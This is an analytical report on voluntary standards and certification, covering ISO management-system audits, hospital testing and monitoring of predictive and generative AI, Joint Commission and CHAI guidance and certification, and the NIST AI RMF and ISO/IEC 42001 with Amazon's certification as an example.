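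In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue that voluntary safety initiatives can play an important part in reducing the risks of the most advanced AI systems. They draw half of their eight lessons for AI companies from nuclear power. The example of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) supports their argument only for industries with similar incentives. Nuclear operators insure one another, and a regulator can close their plants, both of which are unusual in other industries.

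### What an ISO certificate covers

Most industries have nothing like INPO. A company that wants to show it is well run can instead seek certification to an ISO management-system standard. The best known are ISO 9001 for quality, ISO 14001 for environmental management and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security.

These standards require a company to write down how it manages a subject, such as quality, and then follow that plan. For ISO 9001, a manufacturer of brake parts would set quality objectives, describe how it makes and inspects the parts, assign responsibility for each step and record what it does with defective ones. For ISO 14001, it would identify how the factory affects the environment, list the laws that apply and set targets for improvement. For ISO 27001, it would assess the risks to its information, such as theft of customer data, and explain which security measures it has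 chosen and why. All three also require the company to audit itself, correct the problems it finds and have senior managers review the results.

The outside auditor reads these documents, interviews staff and examines a sample of records to see whether the company meets the requirements. If the brake manufacturer's procedure calls for a weekly check of its measuring instruments, the auditor can ask for last month's results. But ISO 9001 doesn't limit the number of defective parts, and ISO 14001 doesn't limit emissions. A factory that aims to cut its emissions by 2% can hold the same certificate as one that aims for 30%. The standards resemble Responsible Care in this respect, but they differ in having an outsider check the company's work.

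Certificates usually last three years. EPCC (2025), a supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh, describes a full audit every third year and a lighter one in each year between to check that practices haven't slipped. Its 2025 audits covered three standards, took two weeks and left the staff exhausted. Companies know roughly when the auditor will come, so they can tidy up their records beforehand, and an auditor who checks a sample of those records may not notice.

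A company hires and pays its own auditor, so an auditing firm that is too strict risks losing the customer to a more lenient competitor, as Kline explains in *ISO 9001 Certification Number*. Accreditation is meant to limit this, because an auditing firm can lose its accreditation for careless work. The supply of competent auditors also varies widely between countries. Ethiopia has fewer than 100 accredited auditors for ISO standards and Germany has 12,000, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025).

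The newest edition of ISO 9001, published on 16 September 2026, requires senior managers to promote a culture of quality and ethical behaviour, according to *ISO 9001:2026 veröffentlicht* (2026), an announcement by the German certification company DQS. Auditors can easily confirm that a company has an ethics statement or has run a training course, but they will find it much harder to tell whether managers behave ethically. The requirement may therefore produce more documents than changes in behaviour. Companies certified to the previous edition will probably have until September 2029 to adapt.

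### How certificates spread

An important reason companies get certified is that their customers require it. Suppose a car maker buys parts from 500 suppliers. Inspecting them all would be expensive, so it requires each to hold an ISO 9001 certificate, and the suppliers pay for the audits. Some suppliers then ask the same of the companies that sell them steel or plastic. In this way, one large buyer can spread a standard to firms it has never dealt with.

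In a recent example from market research, Procter & Gamble committed to the requirements of ISO 20252, a market research standard, for the firms that supply participants for its online surveys. CIRQ, which audits research companies, reported a substantial increase in certifications to the standard and called 2025 its most productive year so far, according to the Insights Association's *CIRQ Marks Busy Year Certifying Research Companies to ISO 20252 Standard*. CIRQ's director cites Procter & Gamble's commitment as proof of the industry's interest in data quality, but suppliers may get certified simply to keep a large customer.

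Companies do give other reasons for adopting standards. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* reports that quality and safety were the main reasons for adoption among 861 users of standards surveyed in 2025, while regulation and supplier requirements continued to justify everyday use. The survey probably understates the role of customers, because quality is a more flattering reason to give than a customer's demand.

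ISO's annual survey counted more than 3.28 million valid certificates at the end of 2025 across all the standards it covers, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). The 2025 edition counts only certificates from accredited auditing firms and is the first to include ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. The figures for 2023 and 2024 below come from Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025).

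| Standard | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | Of which China, 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 (quality) | 837,978 | 1,474,118 | 651,851 | 1,611,729 |
| ISO 14001 (environment) | 300,410 | 676,232 | 381,019 | 739,390 |
| ISO 45001 (health and safety) | 185,166 | 542,527 | 355,480 | 599,532 |

ISO 27001 had 96,709 certificates at the end of 2024, about twice the 47,291 counted a year earlier.

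The 2023 survey probably left out most Chinese certificates, which would explain why the recorded number of certificates rose by 76% for ISO 9001 and nearly tripled for ISO 45001 in 2024. Real growth that fast is not believable for standards that have been in use for years, and the increase for each standard in the table is almost the same size as China's total. The rise of 9% to 11% in 2025 is a more plausible estimate of real growth, although changes in reporting may have contributed to that too.

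Certificate counts are also a poor guide to how well each country's firms are run. The United States had only 28,783 ISO 9001 certificates in 2024, about 2% of the world total. American manufacturers are not obviously worse at quality control than those elsewhere, so the low count more likely reflects how often customers and governments ask for a certificate.

### Whether certified firms perform better

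A simple comparison between certified and uncertified firms can be misleading because firms choose whether to seek certification, just as hospitals chose whether to take part in South Carolina's checklist programme. A well-run company will find an audit easier to pass and may seek a certificate to advertise what it already does well.

Suppose that ordinary factories have 5 injuries a year per 100 workers. The factories that decide to seek certification have only 4 beforehand, and the changes they make reduce this by 20%:

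4 × 0.80 = 3.2

Certified factories now have 36% fewer injuries than ordinary ones (3.2 against 5). But 1.0 of the 1.8-injury difference existed before any factory was certified, so the standard accounts for slightly less than half of it. To separate the standard's effect from the earlier difference, researchers need injury figures from before certification and a comparison group.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) tested whether certification to OHSAS 18001, the occupational health and safety standard that ISO 45001 later replaced, attracts safer workplaces or makes workplaces safer. The study combined confidential records from some of the world's largest certification companies with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces, and found evidence of both. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification,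 and certification was followed by about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses than would otherwise have been expected.

A 20% reduction is large for a standard that sets no limit on injuries. It is also an average for American workplaces that chose to be certified, and firms that seek a certificate only because a customer insists may gain less. Employers report their own injury figures, so some of the fall could reflect changes in what they record. But a better safety system should also lead workers to report more injuries, which would make the study understate the benefit. Bureau Veritas, which sells certification, presents the results in *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* as applicable to health and safety systems in general, but a study of one standard in one country can't support so broad a claim.

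Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 manufacturers listed on American stock markets. Safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability all rose after certification by more than expected. The gains were larger at companies with more complex operations, where a problem in one part can quickly affect another. This fits the idea that a written system is most useful where managers can't keep track of everything informally. But a company may seek a certificate while it is appointing new managers or modernising its factories, and a safety certificate alone is unlikely to have raised profits and sales.

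The best-known evidence on ISO 14001 also favours certification. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others, even after the study controlled for each facility's earlier emissions, legal compliance record and decision to seek certification. The "weak sword" is the compulsory outside audit, whose results stay private. Responsible Care did not require outside audits during the years King and Lenox studied.

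The contrast with Responsible Care is informative because both programmes asked companies to manage pollution without setting limits on it. Outside audits may explain the different results. They give staff a deadline and an auditor to satisfy, and they may discourage badly run firms from applying. Responsible Care attracted firms that polluted more than their peers, while OHSAS 18001 attracted workplaces that were already safer than average. However, Responsible Care came with trade association membership, and firms may have joined for the association's lobbying. The studies also covered different industries and years, so they don't prove that the audits caused the better results.

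An average improvement can hide many firms that changed little. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that some facilities with ISO 14001 certificates had implemented the standard much more thoroughly than others, and that the thorough ones had better environmental performance. A buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell which facilities are which. Thorough implementation may not explain the better performance, since well-managed facilities may both implement standards properly and pollute less for other reasons. The study still shows that certification permits a good deal of adoption in name only, even with an outside audit.

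### Sanctions, inspectors and buyers

King and Lenox concluded that industry codes probably need penalties administered by "informed outsiders". Companies in the same trade are reluctant to punish one another, and outsiders who know little about the work are easy to fool. King later added that successful programmes tend to have a forum for discussing and changing the rules, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. A forum alone is not enough, since Responsible Care had plenty of meetings in the 1990s.

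The penalty need not be frequent or severe. INPO has rarely called on the regulator, and a certified company risks losing only its certificate. That loss can still be costly if the company's main customer requires a certificate, but it matters little if customers never ask for one or the company can easily find another auditor.

INPO's inspectors have an advantage over most certification auditors because they specialise in one industry and see performance data from every plant. They can notice that a pump fails more often at one plant than at similar plants, even if the paperwork is in order. An ISO auditor who spends a few days at a company mostly sees whether it follows its own procedures, so the company can pass with poor procedures as long as they meet the standard.

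Buyers can partly make up for unreliable certificates when they can judge the product themselves. A car maker that receives cracked brake parts soon learns that the supplier's ISO 9001 certificate means little, and can switch suppliers. It gets no such warning if the supplier dumps solvent in a river or stores customer data carelessly. Suppliers can therefore more easily hold environmental management and information security certificates without following the standards, and buyers who care about these areas need audit results or performance data as well as the certificate.

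Such data are often unavailable. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with other firms only because American law required factories to report their toxic releases, whether or not they had signed a code. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

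## Medical AI: reporting guidelines and hospital accreditation

Medical bodies try to influence AI testing in two main ways. Researchers have agreed on guidelines for what published studies of medical AI systems should report, but few journals require authors to follow them. Organisations that inspect hospitals now also offer certificates for managing AI responsibly. Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they test at least some of it on their own patients, but they said so before any accrediting body recommended such testing, and outsiders seldom check.

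### What a published AI study should report

CONSORT is the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. In 2020 an international group of researchers and editors published CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items for trials of AI systems. Under these items, authors should state which version of the algorithm they tested, because the developer may have changed it by the time a hospital buys it. They should explain how they handled missing or poor-quality data, such as a blurred scan. They should also describe any analysis of the system's errors, or justify not having done one.

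TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, covers studies that develop or test a prediction model, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Its 27-item reporting checklist includes how well the model performs in important subgroups of patients, what the researchers did to make it fair and whether others can obtain the code. A version for large language models, TRIPOD-LLM, followed in 2025.

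Neither guideline sets a minimum accuracy. Researchers who tested a sepsis model on 150 patients at one hospital and found that it missed half the cases could comply fully by reporting those facts. Good reporting lets readers see that a test was small or a model poor. The checklist can also improve the test if researchers read it early enough to plan an error analysis they would otherwise have skipped. But CONSORT-AI allows researchers to explain why they did no error analysis instead, so they can follow the guideline without learning where their system fails.

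Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, reviewed 41 trials and found that none met every CONSORT-AI item. In 38 of them (93%), the researchers had not analysed the system's errors. Many of these trials must have begun before the guideline existed, so the results show how far existing practice fell short of the guideline but can't be used to judge its effect.

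*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) found much better reporting. Among 65 recent trials, the median trial reported 90% of the items in the guideline. However, trial reports often omitted the algorithm's version and whether others could access it. Without these details, a hospital can't tell whether the product on offer is the one tested in the trial.

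The guideline probably explains only part of the 90%. Authors reported using it in only 10 of the 65 trials, and only 3 of the 52 journals that published the trials endorsed or required it. Some authors may have followed the guideline without citing it, but a careful trial report would contain much of this information anyway. Journals could do much more to increase the guideline's use, since an editor can refuse a paper until its authors complete the checklist.

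Studies of prediction models have a worse reporting record than trials. In *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2022) examined 152 studies published in 2018 and 2019. The median study reported 38.7% of the items in the original TRIPOD guideline, which had been available since 2015. Only about 5% described the model fully enough for others to use it. These studies predate TRIPOD+AI, so they don't show whether the newer guideline has helped, but incomplete reporting was still common three to four years after the original was published.

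Reporting guidelines also don't cover tools that nobody writes a paper on. Many US hospitals were using a sepsis model from Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, before researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised an alert in 18% of those stays but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It may have done better elsewhere, but a hospital could find out only by testing it on its own patients.

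### How many hospitals test their AI

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of hospitals' information technology. Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 responses in a 2025 paper in *Health Affairs*. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, they found that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy and 44% had evaluated them for bias, meaning that a model works less well for some groups of patients than for others.

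Most hospitals probably did check at least some of their models for bias, although press coverage took Nong's figures to mean that they did not. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US health department brief, separates hospitals that tested most or all of their models from those that tested only some. In 2023, 63% of hospitals that used predictive AI had tested most or all of their models for accuracy and 44% had done so for bias, very close to Nong's figures. Another 29% had tested some or a few for bias. The table shows the brief's figures as shares of hospitals that use predictive AI.

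| Type of check | Any models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2023 | Any models, 2024 | Most or all models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after deployment | not asked | not asked | 79% | 58% |

The share of hospitals doing any testing hardly changed, but those that tested covered more of their models. This improvement came before the main accrediting body published its guidance in September 2025, so the guidance may have had little to do with any further rise in later surveys. Similarly, oximeters were already spreading before anaesthetists had a standard.

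Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found nearly identical rates in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, a peer-reviewed analysis of the same surveys. They also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Such a large increase in one year may partly reflect how hospitals filled in the form. But in 2024, between 15% and 21% of hospitals also answered "don't know" for each type of check. The person answering is usually the chief information officer, who ought to know whether anyone is monitoring the hospital's models.

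The true rates of testing are probably lower than the table suggests. Clinicians usually overstate their adherence to guidelines, and executives may do the same. Only 51% of hospitals replied in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, location and similar characteristics, but hospitals that neglect their AI may be less likely to answer questions about it.

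The question is also broadly worded. In the American Hospital Association (2026) questionnaire, hospitals report what share of their models someone has evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital in a large chain can count a test run mostly on patients at the chain's city hospitals. The form has no questions about how many patients the test included, how accurate the model was or what the hospital did about a bad result.

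Hospitals also disagree about what counts as a test. In May and June 2026, researchers interviewed 27 leaders of US healthcare organisations, as reported in TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*. Of those whose organisations had bought AI tools, 92% said they evaluated them. Some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that a tool fitted into the staff's workflow, while others meant measuring its accuracy, bias and safety over time. Only 44% had a dedicated place to run tests. The percentages are rough because they come from only 27 interviews, but differing definitions of "validation" could easily affect the national survey as well.

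### Money, size and who built the model

According to Chang and colleagues, large, urban and chain hospitals are more likely to report local testing than small, rural and independent ones. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Nong's group found the same for hospitals with higher profit margins. Testing takes an analyst who can extract the right records and clinicians with time to confirm diagnoses, and a small hospital may have neither. Small and independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI at all. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of those in a chain.

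Hospitals that develop their own models are more likely to test them than hospitals that rely on a supplier, according to coverage of Nong's study by MedTech Dive and other outlets. A hospital that builds a model already has the data and staff needed to test it, while one that buys a model may assume the vendor has tested it. Money also explains some of the difference, since hospitals in chains and those with high margins are much more likely to build their own models.

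Epic's customers are more likely than other hospitals to report local evaluation, so relying on a vendor does not always mean less testing. These hospitals may simply be bigger, but Epic may also make testing easier. Most of the leaders interviewed in 2026 said they tested AI with analytics tools supplied with their record system or by another vendor. This is convenient and probably leads to more testing, but the same company may supply both the model and the tools used to evaluate it.

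Hospitals are now adopting generative AI much faster than predictive AI, and they are less likely to build it themselves. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. Use of generative AI tools built into the record system rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The paper says overall use more than doubled, but it compares the 77% with the 32%, which covered only built-in tools. Among hospitals that use generative AI, 85% had some from an outside company other than their record-system supplier, and 29% had developed some themselves, compared with 55% for predictive AI.

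If hospitals mainly test the AI they build themselves, they will test less of the AI they are now adopting. The most common generative tool, in 73% of hospitals, drafts the doctor's notes from the audio of a patient's visit. To check it, someone has to compare the drafts with what the doctor and patient said, which is slower than counting correct predictions. The association's 2026 questionnaire asks separately about testing generative AI, so national figures should eventually show whether hospitals test these tools.

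Hospitals don't seem to wait until they can test AI before adopting it. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) compared hospitals' adoption of generative AI with how much they evaluated their predictive models in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. They concluded, as quoted by TechTarget, that adoption may depend more on a hospital's record-system supplier and money than on its capacity to evaluate AI.

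### Checking a sepsis model every month

An example shows what competent monitoring involves. Suppose a hospital treats 2,000 inpatients a month, of whom 100 develop sepsis. Before switching on a sepsis model, staff run it on the previous year's records. The model flags 70% of the patients who went on to develop sepsis, a measure called sensitivity. The hospital puts a named doctor in charge and decides in advance to investigate any month in which sensitivity falls below 60%.

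Each month an analyst lists every patient who met a fixed definition of sepsis and counts how many the model flagged in time. The list has to include patients the model did not flag, because if staff reviewed only the alerts, a model that had stopped working and sent none would appear to make no mistakes.

In June the model flags only 52 of 100 patients. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because a model with a true sensitivity of 70% would score below 60% in only about 1% of months. The doctor reads the missed patients' records and finds that most lack a result for lactate, a blood test that helps show how ill a patient is. The laboratory had renamed the test in May, so the model was treating the result as missing. Technicians correct the link and rerun the model on June's patients, and it flags 69. Without an explanation, the hospital would have had to adjust the model, replace it or switch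 it off.

A small hospital with 10 sepsis patients a month, using the same model and the same rule, would measure sensitivity below 60% in about 15% of months even if nothing were wrong. If the model's sensitivity really fell to 50%, the rule would trigger in 62% of months, compared with 97% at the larger hospital. The small hospital could combine a year of results to get a clearer answer, but then a broken model might stay in use for most of that year. Some of the gap between large and small hospitals therefore comes from patient numbers, and more staff would not close that part.

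A sepsis model's measured sensitivity can also fall because staff are using the model well. If nurses respond to an alert with early antibiotics, some patients will never become ill enough to meet the definition of sepsis, and their alerts will be counted as false alarms instead of correct predictions. The doctor in charge therefore has to look at how staff treated the flagged patients as well as at the monthly sensitivity figure.

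### Shared monitoring in radiology

Radiologists have an advantage in monitoring AI because they write a report on nearly every scan that an AI tool reads. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry collects the output of AI tools at participating facilities and compares it with these reports.

A registry partly makes up for small hospitals' lack of data. A facility that sees a few brain bleeds a month can't tell much from its own figures, but with a registry it can see whether the same product is doing worse everywhere. If accuracy drops at 30 facilities in the same week, the vendor's latest update is a likely cause. If it drops at only one, staff there should first check their own scanners and data links.

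However, the radiologist's report is an imperfect reference for checking the AI. Radiologists often see the AI's result before they write, and some will defer to it when they are unsure, so agreement between the two can overstate the tool's accuracy. A facility can correct for this by having a second radiologist read a sample of scans without seeing the AI's output, but it has to pay for the extra readings.

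Registry data would also give the College's recognition scheme better evidence than the facilities' own statements it now uses, because a facility can't submit results every month without doing at least some monitoring.

### The Joint Commission's guidance

Hospitals have a stronger reason to listen to the Joint Commission, the oldest and largest accreditor of American health care organisations. Few hospitals could manage without payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. In TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*, Hackensack Meridian Health's chief digital officer explains that most health systems have the Commission's accreditation and that the federal government relies on it in deciding which hospitals can take part in Medicare.

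In June 2025 the Joint Commission partnered with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit with about 3,000 member organisations, including hospitals, patient groups and technology companies. The Joint Commission (2025) promised guidance for over 80% of US health care organisations. That figure is the share the guidance could reach and does not measure how many organisations would follow it.

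The partners published their guidance on 17 September 2025. It was the first formal AI framework from a US accrediting body, according to the National Law Review. A law firm's summary, Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, sets out its seven elements:

- Governance: the hospital has written AI policies and an oversight group with clinical, technical and legal expertise, and keeps its governing board informed.
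- Privacy and transparency: staff tell patients when AI directly affects their care and how the hospital may use their data.
- Data security: contracts limit what vendors can do with patient data, even after someone has removed the names.
- Quality monitoring: the hospital checks that tools work safely, both when it buys them and afterwards.
- Safety reporting: the hospital voluntarily and confidentially reports AI-related incidents to an independent body that can share the lessons.
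- Risk and bias: the hospital finds out whether the developer's data resembled its own patients, and looks for groups the tool serves badly.
- Training: staff learn what each tool can and cannot do.

The advice on monitoring begins before purchase, when the hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool, what it did about bias and whether it will validate or adjust the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. The last question is the most useful, because if the vendor refuses, the hospital must either test the tool itself or rely on results from elsewhere. After deployment, the hospital should keep testing, with more effort for tools that affect patient care more directly, so a sepsis alert would get more attention than a program that predicts missed appointments.

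CHAI (2025) describes the guidance as a set of high-level recommendations for organisations to interpret flexibly. A hospital that checks its sepsis model every month and one that checks it once a year could both plausibly claim to follow it. This flexibility makes sense for small hospitals, which can learn little from one month's data, but it also allows large hospitals to do much less than they could.

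The recommendation on safety reporting has become easier to follow. In August 2026 the patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Staff still have to notice that AI was involved, and a doctor who treats sepsis late may not know that a model should have raised an alert. Reports will therefore probably capture visible mistakes, such as an invented sentence in a clinical note, far better than hidden ones, and they can't replace a monthly count.

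CHAI followed the guidance with more practical playbooks in May 2026. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, CHAI developed them with more than 100 health care organisations, and they cover subjects such as risk assessment, outside vendors and managing a tool from purchase to retirement. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) describes them as a framework for hospitals that want the Joint Commission's new certificate.

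### A certificate for the hospital, not the product

The certificate, called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare, became available on 1 June 2026. It is voluntary and covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. Hospitals can apply without holding the Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation. The Joint Commission (2026) states that the programme does not validate or certify individual AI products.

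Like an ISO 9001 certificate, this one shows only that the organisation has a process in place, so a certified hospital may still be using an inaccurate sepsis model. Certifying the hospital is still reasonable, because the same model can work well in one hospital and badly in another, and a certificate issued to the vendor could not show that difference.

Reviewers look at documents such as policies on permitted and prohibited uses of AI, and at plans for dealing with bias, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). They may also check how hospitals use AI in practice. The first hospital group to earn the certificate says that every AI tool "gets traced like a hospital survey", according to Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). In an ordinary hospital survey, Joint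 Commission inspectors follow individual patients' care from one department to the next and question the staff involved. If they do the same with AI tools, they could discover that nobody has looked at a model's results for months, which a review of policies would miss.

That first recipient was Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health network, which announced its certificate on 29 July 2026 in *HMH becomes first health system to earn responsible use of AI* (2026). The group has 18 hospitals, about 0.3% of the roughly 6,200 in the United States. Even if several other groups have since followed, the certificate covers few hospitals. The programme is only a few months old, so low coverage is to be expected and is not yet a fair basis for judging it.

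Hackensack Meridian was already well prepared for certification. According to the organisation's consultant in Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation's 1st Healthcare AI Certification*, certification took three weeks, but the framework behind it had been in use for four years. The certificate attracted an organisation that was probably already managing AI better than most, just as the safety standard OHSAS 18001 attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries.

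The review did lead to some changes. Before it, the consultant helped the group add procedures for monitoring AI tools after deployment, reporting safety problems and informing patients. The consultant sells this kind of help and plans to launch software for it, so it has an interest in making the process sound worthwhile. Still, it is believable that an outside standard made even a keen organisation fill gaps, at least in its written procedures, though it is unknown whether any model now performs better.

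Smaller hospitals may find the certificate harder to earn. The Joint Commission's leaders say they designed it to work for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). For that to happen, reviewers will have to accept much simpler monitoring from a rural clinic than from a group of 18 hospitals. The same certificate will then cover different levels of monitoring, and patients will have no easy way to tell which level a hospital or clinic has met.

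Hospitals and other health care companies can also seek AI accreditation from URAC, another American accreditor. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes URAC's programme as health care's first. Competition could push accreditors to improve their reviews, but an organisation that fears a strict reviewer can choose a more lenient one, as companies can with ISO auditors.

The Joint Commission could achieve far greater uptake by making AI monitoring a condition of its ordinary accreditation. According to the National Law Review, the 2025 guidance is likely to inform future accreditation requirements. Most hospitals would comply quickly, at least on paper, because they depend on Medicare and use accreditation to qualify for it. Under similar pressure, Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect use of the surgical checklist, but deaths did not measurably fall. To check that monitoring actually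 happens, the Joint Commission's inspectors could choose one model at each hospital and ask for its last 12 months of accuracy figures, the names of the people who reviewed them, and what those people did when the figures fell.

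## The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Most organisations that use AI have no accreditor like the Joint Commission, but two general documents apply to them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 that December. Under both, organisations should test their AI before release and monitor it afterwards, but they decide for themselves how well it has to perform. Auditors certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, while NIST does not check who follows its framework. Several large technology companies hold certificates, but there is little reliable evidence of how widely organisations use either document.

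### What NIST recommends on measurement

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the framework, divides AI risk management into four functions. Suppose an insurance company wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their policies.

- Govern: managers decide who is responsible for the chatbot, how much risk they will accept and how often to review it.
- Map: staff write down what the chatbot is for, who will use it and how it could do harm, for example by telling customers that their policy covers flood damage when it doesn't.
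- Measure: staff test how often it makes such mistakes, and keep measuring once customers are using it.
- Manage: managers decide whether to release it, deal with the most serious risks first and make sure someone can switch it off.

The four functions contain 72 specific items, 22 of them under Measure. Measure 2.3 calls for tests in "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", so the insurer should use questions that real customers have sent, including the badly worded ones. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments involving people who did not build the system, whether colleagues or outsiders. Measure 2.4 covers monitoring in production, and Measure 3.3 calls for a way for users to report problems and appeal against the system's decisions. Measure 1.1 calls for a record of any risk the insurer can't measure or chooses not to.

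Measure 2.6 is the most demanding item. It calls for a system that is "demonstrated to be safe" and whose remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, which the organisation sets itself. If the chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month, an insurer that accepts serious errors in 5% of them and one that accepts them in 0.5% could both meet the item, although the first would tolerate 500 such conversations a month and the second 50.

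The framework is voluntary, and NIST states that it is not a checklist. Organisations may apply all the items or select a few. A company that says it "follows the NIST framework" may therefore run monthly accuracy checks or may only have written an AI policy. NIST is revising this first version.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

An organisation that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has less freedom. The standard has the same structure as ISO 9001 and ISO 27001, and clauses 4 to 10 apply to every certified organisation. Clause 9, on performance evaluation, requires the organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, and how and when to do it, and to keep the results as evidence. Like the older ISO management standards, it also requires internal audits and reviews by senior managers.

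Clause 9 mainly covers the management system, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI. The insurer could partly satisfy it by tracking how many of its AI projects have an up-to-date risk assessment, but that does not measure anything about the chatbot's answers.

The ISO/IEC 42001 requirements closest to AI evaluation and monitoring are in Annex A, a list of controls. The control on verification and validation requires the organisation to define and document how it will test an AI system and what criteria it will use. Another covers operation and monitoring, including performance checks, repairs, updates and support. A third covers event logs, which let staff reconstruct what a system did. An organisation can leave out a control if it explains why in its statement of applicability. For example, a company that only buys AI might leave out some controls on development.

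The controls require the insurer to have criteria for testing its chatbot, but set no maximum error rate. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of the main AI governance documents, notes that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or law. NIST's text goes further by calling for evidence that the system itself is safe. However, a company can ignore that item without anyone noticing, whereas an ISO auditor who finds no test criteria at all should record a failure.

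### Certifying four Amazon services

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced in November 2024 that it had become the first major cloud provider with an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its case shows how certification works, though much of what the auditors saw is confidential.

A company first chooses what the certificate will cover. AWS chose four services: Bedrock, through which customers use AI models from several developers; Q Business, an assistant for office workers; Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. The certificate it announced did not cover Amazon's other AI products, so a customer has to read a certificate's scope to see whether it includes a particular product.

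The company then assesses the risks of the systems in scope. Transcribe, for example, might mishear a drug name in a doctor's dictation. The company selects controls to reduce each risk, such as testing every new version on medical recordings, and lists them in its statement of applicability. If a system could seriously affect individuals or society, the company also has to assess that impact. This work can be useful even without an audit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that if a certified company's AI can take actions on its own, the company must at least have written that down.

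The audit rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board, reproduces them together with newer rules specific to AI. The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents to learn how the system should work and whether the company is ready. In stage 2, they check that the system works in practice and that the company follows its own policies and procedures.

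At Transcribe, an auditor might pick a recent version of the software and ask for its test report. The report would show the recordings used, the error rate, the company's limit for that rate and the name of the person who approved the release. The auditor might then ask what the company did the last time customers complained about errors. If the company had released a version without the test its procedure requires, the auditor would record a nonconformity. The company must correct a serious nonconformity before it can receive the certificate, but for a minor one it needs only an acceptable plan to correct it.

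Auditors examine a sample, and the rules require them to tell the company that this makes their findings uncertain. Suppose a company released 40 new versions in a year and skipped the required test for four of them. If the auditor picks five versions at random, the chance that all five had the test is:

36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 ≈ 0.57

The auditor would miss the problem more often than not. A good auditor wouldn't choose entirely at random, and staff may mention the skipped tests in interviews. Still, a clean audit is much better evidence that a company usually follows its procedures than that it always does.

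A surveillance audit, the lighter yearly check between full audits, includes a review of complaints, changes to the management system and the company's internal audits. AWS reports that it completed its first in November 2025 "with no findings". This is a good result and suggests that AWS kept the management system running after the initial publicity, but the audit is not an independent test of how accurately Transcribe recognizes drug names.

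### Why a certificate doesn't show that a model is safe

A certified company's testing may be poor even if its records are complete. If Transcribe's test recordings included few speakers with strong accents, the service could pass every test and still work poorly for those speakers. An experienced auditor might notice this, but auditors mainly check that the company chose its test set and error limit through a sensible process and then used them.

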